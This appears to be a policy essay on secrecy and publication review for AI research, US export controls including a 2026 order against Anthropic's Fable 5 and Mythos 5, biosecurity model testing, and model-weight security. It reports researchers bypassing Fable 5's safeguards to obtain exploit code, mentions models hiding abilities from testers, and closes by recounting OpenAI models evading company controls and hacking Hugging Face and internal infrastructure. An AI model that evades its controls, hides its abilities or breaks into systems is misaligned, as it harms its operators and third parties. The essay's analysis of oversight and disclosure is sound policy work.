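A competitor could learn a lot from a training recipe, but little from seeing "1.97" instead of "below 2". Anthropic's reason for secrecy is therefore convincing for some kinds of evidence and weak for others, but no independent party decided which evidence it justified withholding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, relied partly on non-public evidence without assessing whether Anthropic should have left it out.

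On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

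Byrne's second request was for vetted access rather than publication, and Anthropic's stated reason is a much weaker argument against that, because MPs do not train AI models. The company might reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let a few committee members read a paper copy under supervision, as officials did with the flu manuscripts in 2012.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worry about trade secrets. It would be fairer to let the company propose redactions and have an outsider, bound by a confidentiality agreement, decide whether publishing each passage would help a competitor.

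### Vetted readers in practice

In 2012, US officials found no workable way to share the H5N1 details with selected readers, but in October 2025 the journal *Science* published a paper that used a similar form of selective sharing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) examined the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Working entirely on computers, the team used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins such as ricin, and thousands of the redesigned versions got past the screening.

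Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the team handled the discovery. It spent ten months working confidentially with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to test the software and write fixes, and did not publish until suppliers had widely adopted them. It then sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, controls access to the sensitive tiers:

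1. A researcher applies to IBBIS with their name, institution and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person and the project are legitimate.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose the material.
4. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. The company believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

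The arrangement avoided several of the obstacles from 2012. The authors wanted it and had time to build it. A nonprofit holds the files, so nobody can demand them from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. But Microsoft described the system four days after *Science* published the paper, so its account covers the design and not how well the vetting has worked since.

An AI training method would meet few of the conditions that made this possible.

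| Condition | DNA-screening flaw | Training method that halves the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can defenders fix the problem? | Yes, suppliers updated their software | No, there is nothing to patch |
| Is a version without the details useful? | Yes, it tells suppliers that they need the fix | Barely, because the method is the main result |
| Who has a good reason to read the details? | Screening companies and some biosecurity researchers | Almost every AI developer |
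| Could anyone notice a reader's misuse? | Sometimes, because the DNA must still come from somewhere | Seldom, because a company can use the method privately |
| Does the danger fade? | Yes, as more suppliers install the fix | Yes, as other researchers find the method |

Vetted access would suit other AI findings better. If researchers find a way to strip the safeguards from several companies' models, those companies should see the method first. They can then fix their hosted models before the public learns how the attack works, although they cannot update weights that people have already downloaded.

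### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers and defenders to different degrees in different fields, which would help explain why the same procedure suits one finding and not another. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they could have found or obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a solution exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to install everywhere.

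On this view, researchers should usually disclose software flaws after warning the maker, because attackers often find such flaws themselves, and a programmer can write a patch in weeks that users receive automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the locks. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better shelter.

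Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed AI closer to locks than to software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. People cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice, and a company trying to detect fake voices might have to monitor every call. Even a published detector can help attackers. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

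The framework works well, but reviewers should apply it to each finding and not assume that a whole field favours attackers or defenders. In the screening paper, the weakness was in software at a limited number of suppliers, so defenders could fix it almost like any other software flaw. A reviewer who considered only the field would have expected biology to favour attackers, since some viruses have no vaccine. AI also varies more than it did in 2020. A model that finds software flaws can help the people who patch them, but no one can patch what a voice-imitating model exploits.

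It is less useful for the halving method, because it covers deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes wider risks such as military instability. A rival state that uses a published method to train better models is not misusing it in this sense. Reviewers concerned with rival states need the delay estimates instead.

Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of a "Goldilocks zone" applies to both aims. The zone contains people who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. For the halving method, these are mainly well-funded developers outside the leading group, because the best laboratories might find it anyway and a criminal group has no data centre. For weights, the zone includes anyone who can run a model but cannot afford to train one.

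### Rediscovery and the one willing publisher

A method stays secret only until someone else finds and publishes it. Suppose ten other teams are working independently on a problem, and each would need five years on average to find a particular method. The first will find it after about six months on average. If all ten would publish, a laboratory that keeps the method secret delays its publication by only about six months on average. If only two would publish, the average delay is two and a half years.

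A laboratory might therefore publish because someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this excuse aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. In the example, a shared norm makes the wait five times as long. But the advice works only for laboratories that might adopt the norm. Reviewers should treat everyone else, including foreign developers committed to openness, as likely to publish. A norm also cannot stop a rival from finding the method independently. If three of the ten teams belonged to the rival, the first of them would find it after 20 months on average.

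OpenAI's o1 is a real case of fast rediscovery. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of the model, which reasons at length before answering, but did not publish the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so the rediscovery may not have been fully independent. Knowing that the approach worked must also have helped DeepSeek.

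The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem they call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for everybody. Suppose 20 laboratories have a finding that would be harmful to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five laboratories it is 23%. The risk is lower if the laboratories discuss the decision, because their errors are then less independent.

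By the same arithmetic, giving several reviewers a veto each makes it more likely that good papers will be blocked. If each of five reviewers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good paper, together they will block about 23% of good papers. A review should therefore reach one joint decision, with a right of appeal, rather than require approval from every office that might object.

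### What safety research loses

Outside researchers who look for dangers in AI systems need to know how developers build them. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets the public see which projects laboratories are pursuing and hold them responsible. Ioannidis asks how anyone can judge companies' claims without a scientific record. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that both published and secret research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

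An exemption for safety papers would help but would be hard to define. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems from people's preferences between pairs of outputs, so that the systems could pursue goals that programmers could not easily write down. The technique later became a standard way to turn a raw language model into a useful chatbot. A reviewer who approved their paper as safety research would also have released an important advance in capability.

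Reviewers can as easily make the reverse mistake and withhold research that developers need. A paper that shows how a model hides its abilities from testers might help one developer build a deceptive model, but others need it to improve their tests. Reviewers could release the finding, give the working code to recognised evaluators and publish the code later. University researchers may resist this because hiring committees give little credit for managed access and it needs funding.

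### Barnett's case for restricting research itself

Publication review leaves a developer free to use whatever it finds. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments may eventually need to restrict some of the research as well. He considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computation. Better methods would steadily undermine any such limit, so he thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, these would cover only work that raises general capabilities or spreads training over many small sites, though he leaves the exact scope open.

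Barnett's argument depends on his view that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. A government can relax a restriction that proves unnecessary, but it cannot make researchers forget a method. The argument is strong if a country wants to restrain AI development everywhere. But a country that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival would hold itself back by restricting its own research, and publication limits or better security would suit its aim better.

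Barnett acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but the researchers could move to an uncooperative country. States may also keep inspectors out of classified programmes, and a state without such a programme would struggle to prove that it had none. The small number of top researchers helps somewhat, since others might notice if several disappeared into a secret project.

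AI systems that do research would weaken this kind of enforcement. Inspectors can interview a hundred scientists, but interviews would reveal little about experiments that thousands of AI agents design and run. METR's estimate that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this problem is close. Inspectors could check the computers instead, since AI agents need chips to run and their developers can log what they do. But inspectors would then have to monitor how people use finished models, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring training.

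### What US law allows

A compulsory review would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), by contrast, a court blocked publication for a few months. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, and allows the government to ask a court to block its release. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin granted that request. He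 accepted that the article was not a set of instructions, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster.

In September, before the appeals court could rule, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. One newspaper's decision to publish was enough to make the order pointless. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. The case shows that a court may stop a technical publication because it would speed up another country's progress. But the order was a preliminary one from a single trial judge, and it concerned the most destructive weapon in existence, under a statute written for that weapon. Congress has passed no equivalent statute for AI, and cheaper training is a much less direct threat.

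The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI. Export rules required a licence to post encryption source code online, where foreigners could download it, although anyone could print the same code in a book. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeal court held that his source code was protected speech. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and too little supervision by the courts. The court withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the larger panel never ruled.

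Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it reasoned that the government can regulate code more easily than ordinary speech because code makes computers do things. The government must still show that the harm is real and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because the export rules had changed.

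A written explanation of a training method is therefore the hardest for the US government to suppress. Code has somewhat less legal protection. How much protection weights have is unsettled, since they are billions of numbers that no reader could follow as an argument. A licensing law would have a better chance in court if it covered a narrow category, set short deadlines and made the government prove its case to a judge whenever an author objected.

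The government has more freedom to review research before publication when the researcher has agreed to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. Officials could put similar terms into contracts that give a developer government data or computing power. A company can also limit what its employees publish, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

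### A procedure a laboratory could adopt

Since the law leaves most of the decisions to laboratories, they are the best place to start. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. When results first appear, the researchers complete a short form. It asks whether the work removes safeguards, reproduces a withheld model, adds a dangerous ability or greatly cuts the cost of training.
2. If any answer is yes, a small panel reviews the work before the researchers circulate a draft. At least one member comes from outside the company.
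3. The panel estimates who could use the finding, how soon others will make it, and what defenders could do with it.
4. It reaches one decision within two weeks and chooses the least restrictive outcome that deals with the danger. A delay has an end date, and the panel records commercial reasons separately from security reasons.
5. An outside auditor reads a sample of the withheld papers and settles disputes over redactions. The laboratory publishes the number of papers it has delayed, cut or refused.

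For the halving method, the panel would probably delay publication for a few months and share the method with government evaluators in the meantime. If the panel learned that a foreign team was about to publish the same idea, it should end the delay early, because secrecy would then mostly keep the method from friendly researchers.

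## License access by nationality under deemed-export rules

A laboratory that does not publish a method still has to explain it to its own engineers, many of whom are not American. Under the deemed-export rule, telling a foreign colleague in California can require the same license as sending the information to that colleague's country. Chipmakers and universities have worked with this rule for decades. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied it to two AI models that customers used over the internet, and by midnight both were unavailable to all users.

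### How the rule works

Suppose an American company wants to show a technical document to an Indian engineer who works in its California office on a temporary visa. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the company goes through five steps.

1. It checks whether the document contains controlled technology. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use some item, such as a chip or a pathogen. The Commerce Control List sets out which technology needs a licence, and for which countries.
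2. It checks whether the engineer would actually receive that technology. Reading the document counts as a release, and so does hearing a colleague explain it. A brief look at a machine may not count, and the mere opportunity to look does not, according to a 2016 BIS rule discussed in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Source code, which programmers write and read, is covered. Object code, the version that computers run, is not.
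3. It identifies the engineer's country. Citizens, green-card holders and people with asylum do not count as foreign. For everyone else, Commerce uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in India who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
4. It looks for an exception. Much listed technology can go to close allies without a licence, and some exceptions depend on who will use it and why.
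5. If no exception applies, it asks BIS for a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application. BIS can approve it, attach conditions or refuse.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military data, are stricter. They count every citizenship a person has ever held and have far fewer exceptions.

### Research that the rule leaves alone

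The EAR do not apply to published information, meaning information generally available to the public, for instance in a journal or on an open website. They also exclude fundamental research, even before publication.

The second exclusion goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s. Defence officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting useful military science from American universities, and in 1982 they had about a hundred papers pulled from an optics conference. That year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities contributed little to the leakage. In 1985 President Reagan settled the matter in favour of openness with NSDD-189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It contrasts this with proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily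 keep to themselves.

The EAR use much the same definition. Researchers who agree to withhold results lose the exclusion, as the flu researchers did, but they may let a sponsor check a manuscript for the sponsor's trade secrets. The exclusion covers only what the researchers produce. If a chipmaker gives a university team confidential design data, the team still needs to check the nationality of everyone who sees it.

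The definition depends on whether researchers intend to publish a result, not on how dangerous the result is. A university group that plans to publish the halving method can discuss it freely with visitors from any country, but a company that discovers the same method and keeps it secret can't claim an exclusion.

### Secret methods that are on no list

Losing the exclusion makes little practical difference to that company, because the control list has no entry for methods of training AI models. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) explains that unlisted American technology is still subject to controls on particular users and uses. For example, the company could not knowingly give the method to a Chinese military intelligence service. But it could normally teach the method to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence. The same engineer would need a licence to see listed information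 about making advanced chips.

Congress told the government in 2018 to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that should be controlled. Before listing one, officials must consider whether other countries are already developing it, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. Cremean argues that most controls on AI software would fail this test, and that agencies have imposed few for that reason. In 2020 BIS listed one narrow kind of AI software, which automates the analysis of satellite images.

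A control-list entry for training methods would have the same drawbacks as a topic list meant to cover the halving method. A broad entry would also force a laboratory to get licenses before its foreign engineers could do much of their daily work.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, put model weights in a new category on the control list, 4E091. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule counted training after the main run toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS would have presumed approval for a group of close allies and denial for everywhere else.

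The control did not apply to open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also exempted closed models that were above the threshold but less powerful than the best open ones. Guarding their weights would have had little point when anyone could download a better model. But the exemption meant that each strong open release, wherever it came from, could have freed some American weights from control.

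BIS aimed the rule at copies of the weights leaving a company and placed few limits on the company's own employees. Deemed exports needed no licence if the recipient was a permanent regular employee of a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of those allies, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. A Chinese engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could therefore have kept working with the weights.

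Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the category stayed in the printed regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. So in June 2026 the United States had an unenforced control on weights and no published control on using a model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Developers could then give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order explicitly disclaimed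 any mandatory licence.

HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model and released it in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

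On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a specified export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Nvidia received some in 2025. Lutnick's letter instead required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

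Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts Anthropic's deadline to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so selected defenders regained access to the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still had access to neither. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request.

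Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for joint research.

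Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm had an interest in criticising the terms because it represented a customer that had sued over the order. However, the German broadcaster DW describes the same terms.

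### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

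Neither ground fits the letter well. The regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered citizens of every country, including Canada and Britain. The statute requires an interagency and public-notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology, and four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether other models still on sale had the same worrying capability.

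In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

A larger difficulty is that a customer who queries Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user gets neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked it.

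Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access gradually releases the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts this, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument for the government: a model's answers might be technology if they contain the information needed to build something on the control list, such as certain hacking tools. But that would justify controlling particular answers, and the letter covered every use of both models, including everyday writing help.

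The government's case for applying the order to Anthropic's own foreign staff is its strongest, because employees who work directly with the weights do receive the technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. Applying the order to staff also did the most damage, since it kept foreign engineers away from a model whose safeguards they might have helped repair.

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and raised a free-speech objection. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. The Dutch dispute over Fouchier's export licence had also ended with the main question unanswered.

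The November rule on overseas data centres licenses chips, not access to models, so it did not settle the question either. The Trump administration reportedly finished the June order's voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers therefore still have no public standard for predicting when another letter might arrive.

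### The government's reasons and the objections

Officials gave different explanations for the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler told Congress that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that such assessments come from CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

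Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed no unusual capability. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's results are right, foreign hackers could get the demonstrated capability elsewhere, and barring them from Fable 5 achieved little.

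A defender of the order could argue that the particular vulnerabilities hardly mattered. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so any broader failure of the safeguards would have given the public much of Mythos 5's hacking ability. Anthropic itself thinks nobody can make a model fully resistant to attacks on its safeguards. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the concern may have been legitimate and rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe.

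Even on that view, nationality was the wrong test. An American criminal can exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the letter did not restrict Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If it could have checked, Fable 5 would have stayed online for every American with the same flaw. Commerce in effect ordered a product recall under a law that gives it no general power to do so.

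Others objected to the procedure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Some suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down that separate designation in August. This history makes the suspicion easier to understand but does not show why Commerce acted.

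The order did change how companies behave, or at least how BIS expects them to behave. Kessler said developers now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a licensing regime in all but name. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary entry on the control list. Every developer could then read and challenge the rule.

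### A biosecurity test with four evaluators

Deemed-export rules had already caused trouble for people who test AI models. Before a release, developers ask specialists to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols and solve problems an attacker would face, and they try to get around its safeguards. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, point out that many of the best specialists are foreign, and that the prompts, answers and reports may all contain controlled information.

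A hypothetical team in San Francisco consists of an American, a Briton, a Canadian and a Chinese national. None of the three foreigners has a green card or a second citizenship. All four can discuss published papers without a licence. The table shows who needs one for three other activities.

| Team member | Reading unpublished details of how to produce Nipah virus (Commerce rules) | Reading a method for weaponising anthrax (arms-export rules) | Using Fable 5 for anything (letter of 12 June) |
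|---|---|---|---|
| American | No | No | No |
| Briton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese national | Yes | Yes, and the State Department would normally refuse | Yes |

Under Commerce rules, the Briton and the Canadian benefit from their countries' membership of the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The arms-export rules have some exemptions for Britain and Canada, but these don't cover biological agents. Under the June letter, the subject of the conversation made no difference. If all four had worked for Anthropic, the letter of 26 June would have let them return to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5. Outside evaluators would have had to be listed in the annex.

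American testers may have a different worry. Commerce Department rules forbid Americans, wherever they are, from supporting the development of biological weapons, and persuading a model to describe one might count as support. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had given no explicit guidance when they wrote in December 2025.

A team also can't be sure in advance which of its work the rules control, because any answer from a model may combine public facts into something new that is controlled. The cautious course is to get licences before the team's foreign members read any transcripts.

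Bloomfield and colleagues say a first licence takes a month or more under either system, while competition pushes laboratories to finish an evaluation within weeks. Suppose the test takes three weeks and a licence takes exactly 30 days. If the company applies on the day the model is ready, the Chinese specialist gets permission nine days after the others have finished. The American would have to work on the anthrax questions alone until then. If the whole team waits for the licence, the test ends on day 51 instead of day 21. Waiting could also use up all 30 days of early access that the June executive order offers the government.

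Companies can avoid some of this by planning ahead, because both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people. These suit a permanent team but are less useful when a company wants to consult a virologist at short notice about a surprising result.

### Proposed safe harbours

Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to create exemptions for genuine biosecurity tests, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a licence for each person. Conditions might include screening staff, keeping records for the government, accepting audits and choosing specialists only from low-risk countries. In the meantime, the agencies could publish guidance, set deadlines for urgent applications and confirm that testing a model does not break the ban on helping weapons programmes. The same exemptions should cover chemical,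 radiological and nuclear risks, which laboratories usually test for at the same time. OpenAI asked the White House for a similar general authorisation in October 2025.

In the example, the low-risk condition would admit the Briton and the Canadian and probably exclude the Chinese specialist. Commerce rules already let the first two see most of the material, so most of the benefit would come from the exemption from the arms-export rules. That is also the harder exemption to get, because it would cover information about weapons.

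The exemptions should not remove a developer's responsibility for what it releases. If a public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, the developer may have made an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues think this risk usefully encourages companies to test carefully. A safe harbour that covered testing and repairs, but not the finished product, would keep that incentive.

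None of this would have helped in June. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Three days after the release, the British testers would have needed a licence to use the model. Any future order of this kind should exempt the developer's security staff and recognised evaluators as soon as it takes effect. Commerce took two weeks to grant an exemption, which covered only one model and selected organisations.

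### Researchers who could work elsewhere

The harm from nationality rules depends on how many people they affect and what those people do next. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the June order locked most of these engineers out of their own models. This overstates the order's reach because many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. The share it does cover is smaller, and nobody has published it.

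Those who do count as foreign are often recent recruits with offers in other countries. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. There is no sign yet of whether he was right, but 18 days is little time for a family to move overseas. Repeated orders would give engineers good reason to look for other jobs, since they could lose access to the main project at short notice.

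The delay formula can roughly estimate how much losing foreign staff would reduce the leader's advantage. In the earlier examples, both sides improve sixfold a year. If the loss of staff reduced the leader's improvement to fivefold, the leader would lose a little over five weeks of its advantage for each year the slowdown lasted. Keeping the halving method from a rival is worth a little under five months. So a rule that protected one such method could be worth a few years of slower research, provided the rival did not find the method independently, which it might well do within a year. The estimate also assumes that the departing engineers retire, but some would join the rival and bring years of experience with them.

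A narrow rule could still make sense. BIS might require licences for nationals of a few rival states to learn unpublished methods on a short list, while deciding applications quickly and protecting people already on the project. It would still have to define those methods, which nobody has done well. A ban on all foreigners does much more harm for almost no extra benefit, because it shuts out Britons and Canadians whose governments are helping to test the models. The exemption for regular employees in the abandoned control on model weights was a better starting point than the letter of 12 June.

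## Protect unpublished methods and weights from theft and copying

A licence requirement doesn't stop people who never apply for a licence. An intruder can copy a developer's weights, an employee or spy can leak its methods, and a customer can train a competing model on its model's answers. A company can try to block a large file from leaving its network, but that won't stop an engineer from talking or a customer from saving answers.

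### Weights and RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into a data centre, and proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer at a given level should be able to stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
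| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To move up the levels, a developer keeps fewer copies of the weights, gives fewer people access, requires two people to approve each use and hires specialists to try to steal them. It can also limit how fast the machines that hold the weights send out data. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 93 days to leave instead of two hours, which gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Machines that answer customers need a looser limit because they send out text all day.

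SL3 is about right for protecting weights from criminals, while protecting them from a rival state calls for SL4 or SL5. RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its strongest models with a standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. It cited RAND's judgment about SL5 in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

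Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends roughly RAND's SL2 for a model that could seriously help with weapons or hacking, and SL3 or SL4 for one that greatly speeds up or automates AI research. Under that scheme, Anthropic's current models would probably need at least SL3, given METR's findings on how much AI already speeds up the company's research.

Outsiders can seldom tell which level a company has reached, because publishing details of its defences would help attackers, but incidents give some idea. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) recounts that during tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the company's controls and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. RAND's levels describe human attackers, but a capable model running inside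 the company is a new kind of insider.

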